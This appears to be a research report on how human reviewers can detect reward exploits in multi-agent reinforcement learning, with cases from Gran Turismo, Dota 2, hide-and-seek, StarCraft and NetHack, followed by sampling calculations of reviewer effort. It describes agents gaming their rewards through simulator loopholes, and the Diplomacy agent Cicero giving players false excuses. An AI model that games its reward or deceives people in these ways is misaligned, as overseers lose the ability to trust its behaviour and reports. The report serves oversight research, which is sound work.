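In April 2019, OpenAI repeated its public test on a larger scale. It said it had known that the one-against-one bot was vulnerable to clever strategies, but did not know how vulnerable OpenAI Five was. Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, and 29 of them won 42 games. In 3,140 of the games that OpenAI Five won, its opponents had quit. Excluding those, it lost about 1% of games. This is good evidence that most opponents could not find a reliable way to beat it. It is weaker evidence that the reward formula was correct,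 because the players were looking for ways to win, and a mistake in the formula doesn't necessarily give them one.

### Blame in Gran Turismo

Sony AI trained GT Sophy for races in which four agents competed against four human drivers. Drivers may touch other cars by accident, but they must not cause unacceptable collisions. The rules leave room for interpretation, so stewards review each incident and decide who, if anyone, deserves a penalty. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that these judgments were difficult to turn into a reward. The game's data showed when an agent had touched another car, but not whether it was to blame, and stewards considered context such as how the contact affected the cars immediately afterward.

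Sony AI's developers began by penalizing every collision. *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes early tests against expert drivers at Polyphony Digital, the company that makes Gran Turismo. The agents were sometimes too timid. They braked around opponents and gave way when another car approached, partly because they lost reward even when the other driver was at fault. To make the effect easier to see, the developers trained an agent with very large penalties. It pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone. A similar penalty had taught the warehouse robots to avoid narrow aisles.

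The obvious improvement was to penalize an agent only for collisions it caused. The developers considered training a program to assign blame, but they didn't have enough labeled examples, so they wrote rules by hand using the data they had and conversations with stewards. Under every version they tried, agents found ways to hit opponents without losing reward. Sony AI does not describe the loopholes, but if a rule always penalized the car behind, for example, an agent could swerve in front of an opponent and brake.

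The problem became clear in an internal test just over a week before the first public event on July 2, 2021. Racing some of Polyphony's best drivers, the agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them too aggressively. The drivers said officials would throw these agents out of the real event. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) says that research had begun in earnest in January, so the warning came more than five months into the project and left almost no time to respond.

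Polyphony's drivers had now caught opposite faults in two rounds of testing, the second after the developers had changed the reward.

### The repair, and how well it worked

In the remaining week, the developers went back to penalizing every collision, but made that penalty small and added larger ones for worse behavior. An agent's total penalty was the sum of three parts.

| Penalty | When it applies | Size |
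|---|---|---|
| Any collision | The agent touches another car, whoever is at fault | Fixed and small |
| Rear-end | The agent hits a car in front of it | Grows with the square of the difference in speed |
| Unsporting collision (Circuit de la Sarthe only) | The agent hits a car from behind or sideswipes it on a straight, or collides in a curve without having been hit from behind | Fixed |

The rear-end penalty quadruples when the difference in speed doubles, so a light tap is penalized much less than a crash. The any-collision penalty matches the rules of racing least well, because it also applies to agents that did nothing wrong. But it is the hardest to exploit, since an agent can avoid it only by not touching any other car. The other two penalties could then target clear misconduct without making the agents avoid every nearby car.

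Wurman and colleagues later trained some agents without the any-collision penalty and others without any of the three penalties. They raced each version four against four on the Sarthe track against copies of the agent that had raced in October 2021, and counted "questionable collisions", a rough measure of contacts that might earn a penalty. Agents became notably more aggressive as penalties were removed, and test drivers and stewards judged both versions much too unsportsmanlike.

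The timidity did not return, even though the agents again lost reward for collisions that were not their fault. Sony AI says this was because the agents had become better at driving close to other cars and the developers had chosen better opponents for training. To test the effect of opponents, it trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Those that trained against aggressive agents learned to keep away from other cars and were less competitive. Training against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved agents gave the best results for both collisions and competitiveness. So a steward who sees an agent driving into people can tell that something is wrong, but the cause may be the training opponents, and correcting the reward alone might not help.

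The repaired agents drove acceptably, though not more cleanly than people. In July they received two collision infractions and one warning, while the human drivers received one infraction and won by 86 points to 70. In October the agents won by 104 to 52. In the Sarthe race, which had the most incidents, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings. These infraction counts are too small to show a real difference in conduct.

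The start at Sarthe also shows why reviewers need to watch agents race against people. Wurman and colleagues note that eight copies of GT Sophy might get through the first chicane, a tight sequence of bends, fairly smoothly. With humans in the race, the start was always chaotic, so a reviewer who had watched only agents racing each other might have seen nothing wrong. The developers tried many reward functions before the test drivers accepted one for the start, and the October agents used a separate policy for the first 2,100 meters. Even so, the agent that started in first place collided with a human in that chicane and fell to last, but recovered to win.

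By October the developers had also made better use of their experts' time. They narrowed down thousands of saved policies with automatic measures of lap times, collisions and driving off the course, then scored the rest on particular racing skills. A committee reviewed the rankings, charts and videos and chose a small group to race against one another. The test drivers raced only against the finalists, but this meant they could not comment on anything the earlier filters had removed, and the final choice favored agents they found acceptable.

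### Why the drivers could see the fault

Polyphony's drivers did not need to know the reward formula, because they already had a standard for fair racing, and the stewards who would judge the event applied the same one. If experienced stewards agree that a driver is unsporting, no more authoritative measure could prove them wrong. Opinions about Dota strategy have less authority, because an unusual approach may be better. The professionals who praised or criticized OpenAI Five were predicting what wins games, and the agents' results could contradict them.

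Collisions are also easy to observe. Most involve two or three cars in one part of the track, and a replay shows the contact and what happened afterward. In the internal test, the drivers themselves were hit. The level-25 penalty had no victim, and its effect, if any, would have been that a hero did not do something, such as collect experience. To recognize that as a fault, an observer would have needed to know what the hero would otherwise have done.

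Before a review starts, a team can use this difference by asking, for each item in the reward, what an expert would see if its value had the wrong sign or were ten times too large. With the rear-end penalty, the expert would see cars crashing into one another in the first case and hanging back in the second. If nobody can name a visible result, as with a penalty that applies only at the end of a long game, the team should not count on reviewers to find the mistake.

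Neither project had more than ten players in a game, which probably helped reviewers. Viewers of a Dota 2 map can see that five heroes are in the same lane, and stewards can review every serious collision among eight cars. With hundreds of cars, each collision would be just as visible in a replay, but someone would have to find the right replay.

### After the races

Sony ran into a version of that problem when it added GT Sophy to a commercial game, Gran Turismo 7. The agent first appeared there in February 2023, on four circuits. By November it was a permanent feature and could drive more than 340 cars on nine tracks, with a choice of nine dry tire compounds. If every combination were possible, that would make more than 27,000. A test driver would need about 4,600 hours to run just one ten-minute race with each.

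Sony AI says automated tests, running in parallel on more than 1,000 consoles, helped Polyphony meet its deadlines. It does not say which tests checked sportsmanship or how often people reviewed the results. Human judgment still played some role, since the two companies worked together to balance the agents' behavior for the version released in March 2025, which could drive more than 500 cars.

Sony AI's researchers have also worked on automating reward design. In 2025, Ma and colleagues used language models to write reward code from a short description, such as driving fast, staying on the track and avoiding collisions. The resulting agents were competitive with GT Sophy. This could save much of the work of writing and adjusting a formula by hand. But the agent that pulled over to let everyone pass and the one that won in October both avoided collisions, so someone who knows racing still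 has to look at how the agents do it.

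## Telling an exploit from a clever strategy

Polyphony's drivers could recognize unfair driving because motor racing already had a standard for it. Reviewers of other tasks often have no such standard, so they have to judge for themselves whether an unexpected behavior is a fault. Their first impressions can be wrong. One Dota 2 bot seemed to be playing badly when it lost health early, but it turned out to be baiting its opponents. The judgment can be difficult even for people who wrote the rules and the reward themselves. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the developers described one behavior both as a new skill and as an unwanted exploit.

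### Six strategies in one game

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used self-play to train a team of one to three hiders and a team of one to three seekers. The teams played in a simulated arena with randomly placed walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

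An episode lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earned reward during that period. At each later step, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Every seeker received the opposite. Agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps, so they learned to use them only because it helped them hide or seek.

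| Stage | What the agents learned | Episodes of training by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defense | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
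| Box surfing | Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defense | Hiders lock every box before building | About 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also reports that the first four stages did not surprise Bowen Baker and his colleagues. They had expected ramp defense to be the last stage, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. Baker told Quanta that they were "definitely surprised" by box surfing. OpenAI described six strategies, "some of which we did not know our environment supported".

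About 270 million episodes passed between the appearance of ramp defense and that of box surfing. A reviewer who watched the agents after 200 million episodes would have seen hiders securing the ramps and could reasonably have concluded that the agents had finished learning, even though the loophole that allowed box surfing had been in the simulator from the beginning. A long stretch without new behavior is therefore weak evidence that the agents have found every exploit.

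A simpler test arena might also have hidden the exploit. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, teams of one to three agents reached only four stages, and one-against-one games reached two. With walls, even one hider and one seeker reached all six. The layout mattered more than the number of agents in this game, so reviewers who use a simpler environment to save time may be removing the conditions an exploit needs.

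### How a seeker rides a box

By the fifth stage, the hiders have locked both ramps at the edge of the arena. The seekers can't move the ramps but can still climb them.

1. A seeker drags an unlocked box next to a locked ramp.
2. It climbs the ramp and steps onto the box, which is too high to climb from the floor.
3. It grabs the box it is standing on, which ties the two together.
4. It uses its ordinary move action. This applies a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the floor.
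5. The box moves with the agent, and the seeker rides it to the fort and jumps inside.

A person standing on a box could not glide around a room this way. People walk by pushing backward against the floor, but someone on a box can only push against the box, so neither moves across the room. The simulated agents have no legs, and the designers replaced walking with a force on the body. That simplification is reasonable while the agent is on the floor, but when the agent is on a box, the force acts like a push from outside and can move them both.

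In their main results, Baker and colleagues present box surfing as the fifth stage of increasingly sophisticated tool use. In their discussion, they list it among the unwanted ways agents exploited "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". Both descriptions make sense, depending on the aim. Box surfing is a positive result if the aim is to find out whether competition keeps producing new strategies, but a fault if the aim is to train skills for a physical robot, which will never be able to do it.

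Krakovna and colleagues' post on specification gaming (DeepMind, 2020) explains the difference in terms of the task specification, which includes the training environment as well as the reward. An ingenious agent finds a welcome new solution if the specification is right and a loophole if it is wrong. For simulator bugs, the post attributes the underlying problem to "a failure of abstraction" rather than to the bug itself, which fits the missing legs well. But the distinction doesn't help much during a review, because the reviewer is usually trying to find out whether the specification is right.

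### Running out of the arena

An earlier exploit was easier to judge. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the first versions of the arena had no boundary. Hiders learned to grab a movable wall and run backward with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. They had a head start, so the seekers could never win. The developers added walls around the play area and a penalty for leaving it. According to the 2019 paper, the penalty was −10 for going too far outside an 18-meter square.

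A penalty like this has to apply for as long as the agent stays outside. Each episode has 144 steps with rewards, so a hider who stays out of sight throughout earns 144 points, and a single 10-point penalty would be too small to discourage it from going outside.

The exploit may not have appeared in every training run. The technology site Packt Hub, summarizing OpenAI's post, reports that without a penalty, hiders learned to run endlessly only "in rare cases." If so, a developer who trained the agents once and watched them carefully could have seen nothing wrong and released the same unbounded arena.

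Even with the boundary in place, hiders later learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle and force it through the wall, where no seeker could reach it. Seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at a particular angle. Forcing a ramp through the wall serves the same purpose as locking it at the edge of the arena. Almost anyone would call the first an exploit and the second a strategy, but a count of usable ramps would be the same for both.

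### Three questions for strange behavior

A reviewer can sort most cases like these by asking three questions. They are a working aid, not a validated procedure.

1. Does the behavior break a rule of the task, or a fact about the world that the simulator should have respected?
2. Would the designer have forbidden it if someone had asked beforehand?
3. Does it survive a small change to the simulator?

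| Behavior | Breaks a rule? | Forbidden if asked? | Survives a small change? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders lock ramps at the edge | No | No | Yes. In an arena where they could not lock ramps, they pulled them inside the fort | Strategy |
| Hiders push a ramp through a wall | Yes, walls should be solid | Yes | Probably not, if the simulator handled contact more accurately | Exploit |
| Hiders run away forever | No | Yes | No, a boundary stopped it | Exploit |
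| Seekers surf on boxes | No rule of the game, but it defies physics | Depends on the purpose | Not if agents could push only while on the floor | Exploit, if the skills must work outside the simulator |

The first question is the easiest to answer but misses a lot, because designers leave many rules unwritten. Cicero, an agent that Meta built for the negotiation game Diplomacy, had a rule that its messages should match its plans. In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, says that Cicero sent nothing when an honest message would have hurt its position. In the next round it often apologized, saying it had not seen the other player's message in time. Players frequently accepted this as an understandable mistake. The excuse was false, but it wasn't about a plan, so the rule did not cover it. A reviewer who read one of these conversations would probably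 have accepted the excuse too, and would have needed to read several to notice that the apologies followed convenient silences.

The second question covers unwritten rules, but reviewers should ask it about the task's purpose, not its conventions. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 in 2016, some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move was a shoulder hit, which Go students learn to play on the third or fourth line, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth. A teacher asked beforehand might well have advised against the move, but would not have objected to it if it won. More precisely, then, the question is whether the designer would object even if the behavior worked. The answer should ideally come from someone who has heard the behavior described but hasn't seen the score, since success makes it tempting to approve.

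The third question needs an experiment in which the reviewer changes the feature the behavior seems to depend on and runs the same policy without further training. To test box surfing, for example, a developer could make the move action work only when an agent is touching the floor. A policy may also fail because it can't cope with any change, so the developer should make an unrelated change of similar size for comparison. The hide-and-seek agents would probably have passed that check, since the hiders' reward fell only gradually when Baker and colleagues raised the number of ramps from two to three or four.

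The change should affect only features that the designers would be willing to alter. Preventing agents from locking boxes would end fort building, but locking is part of the game. The change also has to affect the feature that makes the behavior possible. In another of the team's experiments, hiders had to protect food from seekers, and the developers hoped they would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders surprised the team by pushing the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walling them in with boxes. The developers tried different penalties for going near the outer walls, but the hiders trapped the seekers every time because the seekers were frozen at the start in every version.

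A behavior can also survive a change and still be unacceptable. *AI Finds A Way* describes a reinforcement-learning controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnets. The controller stabilized the plasma using coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. The strategy worked on the real machine, so it did not depend on a simulator bug. The plasma physicists agreed that it was new but asked the researchers not to use it again, because it put mechanical strain on the reactor. The researchers removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully.

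The same questions apply to what several agents do together. Suppose two warehouse robots start handing parcels to each other halfway down an aisle. No rule forbids it, and a supervisor would probably accept it if every parcel still reached the right station. The reviewer can then have the scanner count each parcel only once. If the handovers continue, they probably save travel time, but if they stop, the robots were probably collecting extra points for repeated scans.

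### What the numbers did not show

These questions help only after someone has noticed strange behavior. Baker and colleagues considered three kinds of measurement that might replace watching the agents, and argued that each is ambiguous.

Reward is a poor guide because the two teams' rewards are opposites. If both teams improve at the same rate, the reward curve stays flat, just as it does when neither improves. A team's reward can even fall as its strategy improves. The hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered surf defense, probably because teams of one or two did not have time to lock every box.

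Skill ratings such as TrueSkill can show that a policy is getting better, but not whether it has found a new strategy or improved at an old one. A seeker could gain the same number of points by learning to surf as by learning to chase faster.

The third kind is statistics about objects, such as how far boxes moved and how many the agents had locked. Several of these tracked the stages well. For example, the number of boxes locked during the preparation phase rose when hiders learned surf defense. But box surfing caused only a slight increase in box movement. That statistic measured distance but not direction, so it could not distinguish a seeker riding a box toward a fort from one dragging it elsewhere. Choosing a revealing statistic is also much easier after someone has seen the behavior. Baker and colleagues expected that designing enough statistics would become difficult and laborious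 in larger environments.

They made a similar forecast about watching agents, writing that as environments grow and competition becomes more open-ended, "evaluating progress by qualitative observation will become intractable". This is plausible because, in their measurements of training speed, agents needed 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defense. At about 1,080 episodes per second, people could watch only a tiny sample even of this small game. But they did not measure how well reviewers did as the number of agents grew, and they were concerned with judging what agents had learned, not with finding bugs. Baker also told Quanta that tens, hundreds or thousands of agents would be a challenge, but the article attributes this mainly to the computing power required.

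As an alternative, the team used five transfer tests, which measure whether agents can reuse what they learned in hide-and-seek. Each test puts a single agent in a new task with similar objects. They compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with agents that started from scratch and with agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the agents trained to explore and the agents starting from scratch on three tests: locking a box and returning to the starting point, discovering the order in which to lock four boxes, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore at counting boxes that had disappeared behind walls. In the last test, building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final reward as the agents starting from scratch but learned slightly more slowly, even though they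 had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse easily.

The tests have a more basic limitation as a way to find exploits. Only the test with the hidden locking order included ramps, so an agent could not have surfed on a box in the other four. In the test with ramps, an agent that surfed between rooms might simply have scored higher. Every test had only one agent, so none could reveal a fault in how agents affect one another.

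*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report by MirroS, describes a recent version of the game with one hider and one seeker that already had general knowledge from pretraining. The agents acted by writing short programs, and after every round of five games they wrote down lessons for the next. The hider built shelters by round 4 and the seeker used ramps by round 10, or within about 50 games. The report cautions that their efficiency can't be compared directly with that of the 2019 agents, which had to learn everything from scratch. This version would be easier to review, because a reviewer could watch all 50 games and read the lessons. But agents that learn this quickly could also find an exploit before anyone has scheduled a review.

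### How people noticed 26 surprises

*AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026, collects 26 firsthand accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, with welcome discoveries as well as exploits. The paper does not tally the ways people noticed these surprises or how many involved several agents, so the tally below is this report's own, and some cases are debatable.

| How the surprise came to light | Several agents learning together | One system playing against opponents | Other models that interact | One system alone | Total |
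|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People watched it, played against it or examined its output | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| A result looked too good or too bad, and researchers investigated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The account does not explain it | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 26 |

In 11 of the 14 accounts that explain how people noticed the behavior, somebody noticed it by looking directly at what the system did. None of the 14 discoveries came from an automatic test designed to catch exploits. This supports the case for expert review, but less strongly than it might seem, because researchers describing a surprise are likely to include the moment when they saw it.

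Only one account of agents learning together clearly shows an exploit being caught by looking at their behavior. It comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where each agent controls one unit in a small battle. Jakob Foerster recalls that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going as planned. When they looked at the behavior, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, after which the game's built-in AI took over and fought the battle for them. The developers changed the boundary to prevent this. Anyone who knew what the agents were supposed to do could have recognized the problem in a replay, but the team had no reason to watch one while rewards were rising.

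All five accounts of agents learning together involve small groups, such as the hide-and-seek teams and pairs of players in a repeated game. The collection therefore contains almost no evidence about whether people would notice an exploit among hundreds of agents.

### The exploits nobody noticed

A catalogue like this can show that certain exploits happen and what they look like, but not what share of them people notice, because it includes only exploits that someone noticed. The catalogue would be the same whether 30 surprises of this kind had occurred in these projects and people had caught 87% of them, or 2,600 had occurred and people had caught 1%.

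The tally has the same problem. It omits exploits that people missed because nobody was watching, so the 11 surprises that people found by looking can't show how often looking fails. The problem also affects claims about how common exploits are. *AI Finds A Way* argues that AI agents routinely come up with inventive solutions, including mischievous ones. That may be true, but 26 accounts chosen for being surprising can't establish it without a count of the training runs in which nothing surprising happened.

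People are also more likely to catalogue memorable stories. An agent that eats something to make itself hallucinate is more fun to describe than one that does slightly less than its share of the work. Faults between agents may be left out most often, since an idle teammate or a slightly inefficient division of labor is neither funny nor easy to show in a video.

The hallucination example comes from a real experiment in the dungeon game NetHack. Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. It succeeded 40% of the time, which surprised them. When they examined its games, they found that it stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate. Monsters then appeared as other creatures at random, and a monster that looked like the Oracle satisfied the reward check. Earlier, less capable algorithms had trained in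 the same environment without finding this loophole, so even a perfect review of their behavior would have missed it.

A team can avoid part of the selection problem in its own records by recording, along with every exploit, how many episodes people reviewed, how they chose them and how many contained nothing unusual. If the team picked some of those episodes at random, it can estimate how often reviewers recognize a given exploit, which it can't do from a collection of anecdotes. The estimate will still leave out exploits that reviewers watch but don't recognize.

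## Working out how much to watch as agents are added

If a team records how many episodes its reviewers watched and how it chose them, it can calculate how strongly a review that found no faults suggests that there are none. When a reviewer watches 100 randomly chosen episodes and reports nothing, there may be no fault, a fault may be too rare to have appeared in those episodes, or it may have appeared without the reviewer recognizing it. The calculation is short for one or two agents, but with more it also depends on which agents the reviewer was watching.

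### The chance of catching a fault at least once

The calculation uses the share of episodes that show the fault (p), the chance that the reviewer recognizes the fault in an episode that shows it (d), and the number of episodes the reviewer watches (k).

1. A random episode leads to a catch with probability p × d, because the fault has to appear and the reviewer has to recognize it.
2. The episode therefore goes by without a catch with probability 1 − pd.
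3. If the episodes are independent, all k go by without a catch with probability (1 − pd)^k.
4. The chance of catching the fault at least once is 1 − (1 − pd)^k.

To have a 95% chance of catching the bug, the reviewer must watch k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pd) episodes, rounded up. When pd is small, this is about 3 divided by pd.

| Share of episodes showing the fault | Episodes needed if d = 1 | If d = 0.23 | If d = 0.08 |
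|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 129 | 373 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,301 | 3,744 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,024 | 37,446 |

The values 0.23 and 0.08 are only examples, taken from the average recall with and without AAR/AI in the StarCraft II experiment. For a reward bug in another task, d could be much higher or lower.

If each episode is a 20-minute game, the middle row comes to about 100 hours of watching for a perfect reviewer, 434 hours for one with d = 0.23 and 1,248 hours for one with d = 0.08. Few teams will watch for that long. A reviewer who watches 100 episodes has a 63% chance of catching a fault that appears in 1% of episodes if d = 1, a 21% chance if d = 0.23 and an 8% chance if d = 0.08. If a reviewer with d = 0.23 sees no fault in 100 episodes, the team still can't rule out, at the 95% level, a fault that appears in one episode in eight.

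The formula also assumes that the reviewer has a fresh chance to recognize the fault each time it appears, which is often false. A reviewer who doesn't know that every parcel has an assigned packing station will see nothing wrong when a robot delivers one to the wrong station, even after a thousand more episodes. For that reviewer and that fault, d is zero, so more watching does not help.

An average d of 0.23 could describe two different groups. In one, every reviewer has a 23% chance of recognizing the fault each time it appears, and anyone who watches 1,301 episodes will probably catch it. In the other, 23% of reviewers always recognize it and the rest never do. A randomly chosen reviewer from the second group has at most a 23% chance of catching the fault, however long they watch, and the team would need 12 reviewers to be 95% sure that at least one could recognize it. Real groups probably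 fall between the two. If the same person misses a seeded fault several times in a row, the team should stop adding episodes and find someone with different knowledge.

When reviewers have similar knowledge, they should usually watch different episodes. Two people with d = 0.23 who independently watch the same episode have a 41% chance of recognizing a fault in it. But if the fault is rare, the team is about 13% more likely to catch it when the two watch separate episodes. It still makes sense for reviewers to share a few episodes so that the team can compare their reports.

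### Rare faults are harder to recognize

The formula treats p and d as separate, but people also become worse at recognizing things they seldom see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% of trials did.

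Suppose a team plants faults in half of its test episodes, finds that d is 0.93, and plans to watch 321 episodes for a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears in 1% of episodes. If d then falls to 0.70 because real faults are rare, those 321 episodes give only about a 90% chance, and the team would need 427 to reach 95%. The loss is modest here but would be larger for a task where reviewers' attention drops more steeply.

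Experience doesn't remove the problem, which also affects trained radiologists and airport security staff, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that researchers tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only occasional bursts of trials with common targets and feedback helped people find more rare targets, and these also increased false alarms. The experiments didn't involve reviewing agent behavior, but a team could try the same remedy by starting each session with a few episodes that contain known faults and immediately telling reviewers what they missed.

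### Counting pairs and groups

So far, this report has assumed that the reviewer can see everything in an episode. That is reasonable for two robots but not for a hundred, because the reviewer may be looking somewhere else when the fault appears.

Each of n agents can pair up with n − 1 others. The product n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Some faults need three or more agents. For example, three robots could pass a parcel around in a ring without any handing it straight back. Each agent is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2^n possible groups. Leaving out the empty group and the n groups with a single member gives 2^n − n − 1 groups of two or more.

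Suppose a reviewer can follow four agents at once and picks them at random for each episode. Four agents make six pairs and n agents make n(n − 1)/2, so the chance that a given pair is in view is 12/(n(n − 1)). The last column of the table assumes that only one pair has the fault, that the fault shows in 1% of episodes, and that d is 0.23 when both agents are in view.

| Agents | Pairs | Groups of two or more | Chance a given pair is in view | Episodes for a 95% chance of a catch |
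|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26 | 60% | 2,170 |
| 8 | 28 | 247 | 21% | 6,077 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 | 13% | 9,768 |
| 100 | 4,950 | About 1.3 × 10^30 | 0.12% | About 1.07 million |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | A number with 3,011 digits | 0.000012% | About 11 billion |

Replaying the same episode helps less than one might expect. A reviewer who watches four robots at a time could follow each of 100 robots once in 25 viewings. Seeing every pair of robots together would take at least 825 viewings, or 275 hours for a 20-minute warehouse shift.

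These figures describe a bad case, in which one particular pair is at fault and the reviewer doesn't know where to look. The number of groups is an even less useful measure of work, because nobody checks groups one by one and a single view of a busy aisle shows many of them. But the table shows that a team going from 8 agents to 100 can't keep the same protection by watching twelve times as much.

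### How many agents a person can follow

The figure of four comes from research on multiple object tracking, in which people try to track certain moving objects among others that look the same. In the first formal study, by Pylyshyn and Storm, people followed one to five crosses among ten and pressed a key when one of theirs flashed. *A critical systematic review of the Neurotracker perceptual-cognitive training tool* reports error rates of 2% when people followed one cross and 14% when they followed five.

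Researchers first thought people could follow about four moving objects at once, but the limit depends on speed. Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026), in *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, explain that people can follow as many as eight or nine slow objects but perhaps only one very fast one. In their first experiment, 17 people followed four of eight identical discs for four seconds. They identified all four correctly in 97% of trials at the lowest speed, 90% at the middle speed and 82% at the highest. In a second experiment, people still followed four discs but did worse when there were more discs to ignore. A reviewer watching four robots may therefore lose track of them more often in a crowded warehouse.

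Four is also a high estimate for some kinds of fault. *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* (Jiang, Matuk and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at three or four objects when people only need to know which ones belong to the set, but at one or two when they must remember which object is which. To recognize the warehouse robots' parcel loop, a reviewer has to remember which robot delivered what. If the reviewer can follow only two robots, the chance of following the right pair among 100 falls from 0.12% to 0.02%.

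Unlike people in tracking experiments, a reviewer of recordings can pause, rewind and label the objects. Jiang and colleagues recommend showing each object's path so that viewers don't have to remember it, though too many paths clutter the screen. Tools like these let a reviewer learn more from a recording than they could take in live, but each episode takes longer to review.

### Supervising robots is a different task

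Research on supervising robots might seem to offer a more direct answer. In that field, fan-out means the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, proposed a simple formula for it:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, and interaction time is how long a person must spend attending to it. If a robot works for 12 minutes after each command and needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can operate four. Interaction time includes deciding which robot needs help and remembering what it was doing, so it tends to grow as the person takes on more robots.

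Olsen and Wood tested the formula by having people race to find ten targets in a simulated maze, with 18 robots available. They measured fan-out as the average number of active robots. In a maze with many obstacles, fan-out was 1.46 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.94 for robots that could bounce off obstacles and 5.11 for robots that could plan a route. With fewer obstacles, fan-out for the planning robots rose to 9.09. When people had to scroll to see the whole maze, it fell from 5.11 to 3.97.

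These numbers don't measure how many agents one person can review. Fan-out rises when robots need less help, and a faulty agent may need no help at all. In the maze experiment, a robot counted as active when it was moving. A warehouse robot that spent its whole shift delivering the same parcel would also count as active, and its supervisor would have no reason to look at it.

The formula is still useful for planning if the team changes what it measures. If a reviewer takes five minutes to check one agent and the team wants every agent checked once per hour of operation, one reviewer can cover at most 12 agents, before allowing for breaks or time spent switching between agents. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) gives a reason to treat such a figure as an upper limit. It found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people can handle, because they do not separate how long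 a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. Reviewers may also misjudge how long they can leave an agent unchecked.

### What happens to recall as the number grows

An experiment could settle the matter by giving reviewers faults to find among 2, 10 and 100 trained agents and measuring their recall each time. A limited search, mostly of research on robot swarms, found no such study. Any curve of recall against the number of agents is therefore a guess, including one calculated from the table above.

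The closest experiment used simulated drones that followed fixed flocking rules. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colors. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and people had to say what color it was. The study mainly tested the effect of changing the number of drones from one clip to the next. Changes of two or four drones had no clear effect on accuracy. Compared with clips where the number stayed the same, accuracy was lower after an increase of eight or more drones and higher after a decrease of that size.

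A vanishing drone is much simpler than a training bug, and software could report it automatically, as Hunt and colleagues point out. Their result still suggests an easy precaution. A reviewer who has to watch some replays with 8 agents and others with 24 should probably work up to 24 gradually, or treat the first 24-agent replay as practice.

People also generally found larger groups more demanding to control in *From One to Many* (Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues, 2024), where 18 people used a single button to keep between 1 and 15 moving robots inside an arena. Kaduk and colleagues asked participants how difficult the task felt, not how much they noticed.

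### Faults that show in the whole group

Reviewers can catch some faults without following individual agents. Jiang and colleagues report that people can accurately judge the average speed, direction or size of a set of objects no matter how many there are. If all 100 warehouse robots slow down near one station, a reviewer can see it at a glance.

People can recognize a group pattern even when most of the group isn't taking part. In *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, Walker (2017) showed 72 people videos of 2,048 simulated robots. Some of the robots gathered at a point, moved together as a flock or spread out, while the others moved at random. After each correct answer, Walker increased the share of robots moving at random. On average, people could still name the behavior when 85% of the robots were moving at random and only about 300 were following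 the pattern. Many said they had relaxed their focus and looked at the whole screen.

This result probably overstates people's ability a little, because a lucky guess at a high level of noise counted as successful recognition. Participants also did worse when every robot was moving at random and the right answer was "no pattern". A reviewer of a large group may likewise report coordination that isn't there, which would lower precision. Walker's participants also knew which three patterns to expect, while a reviewer looking for an unknown fault doesn't know what pattern it will produce.

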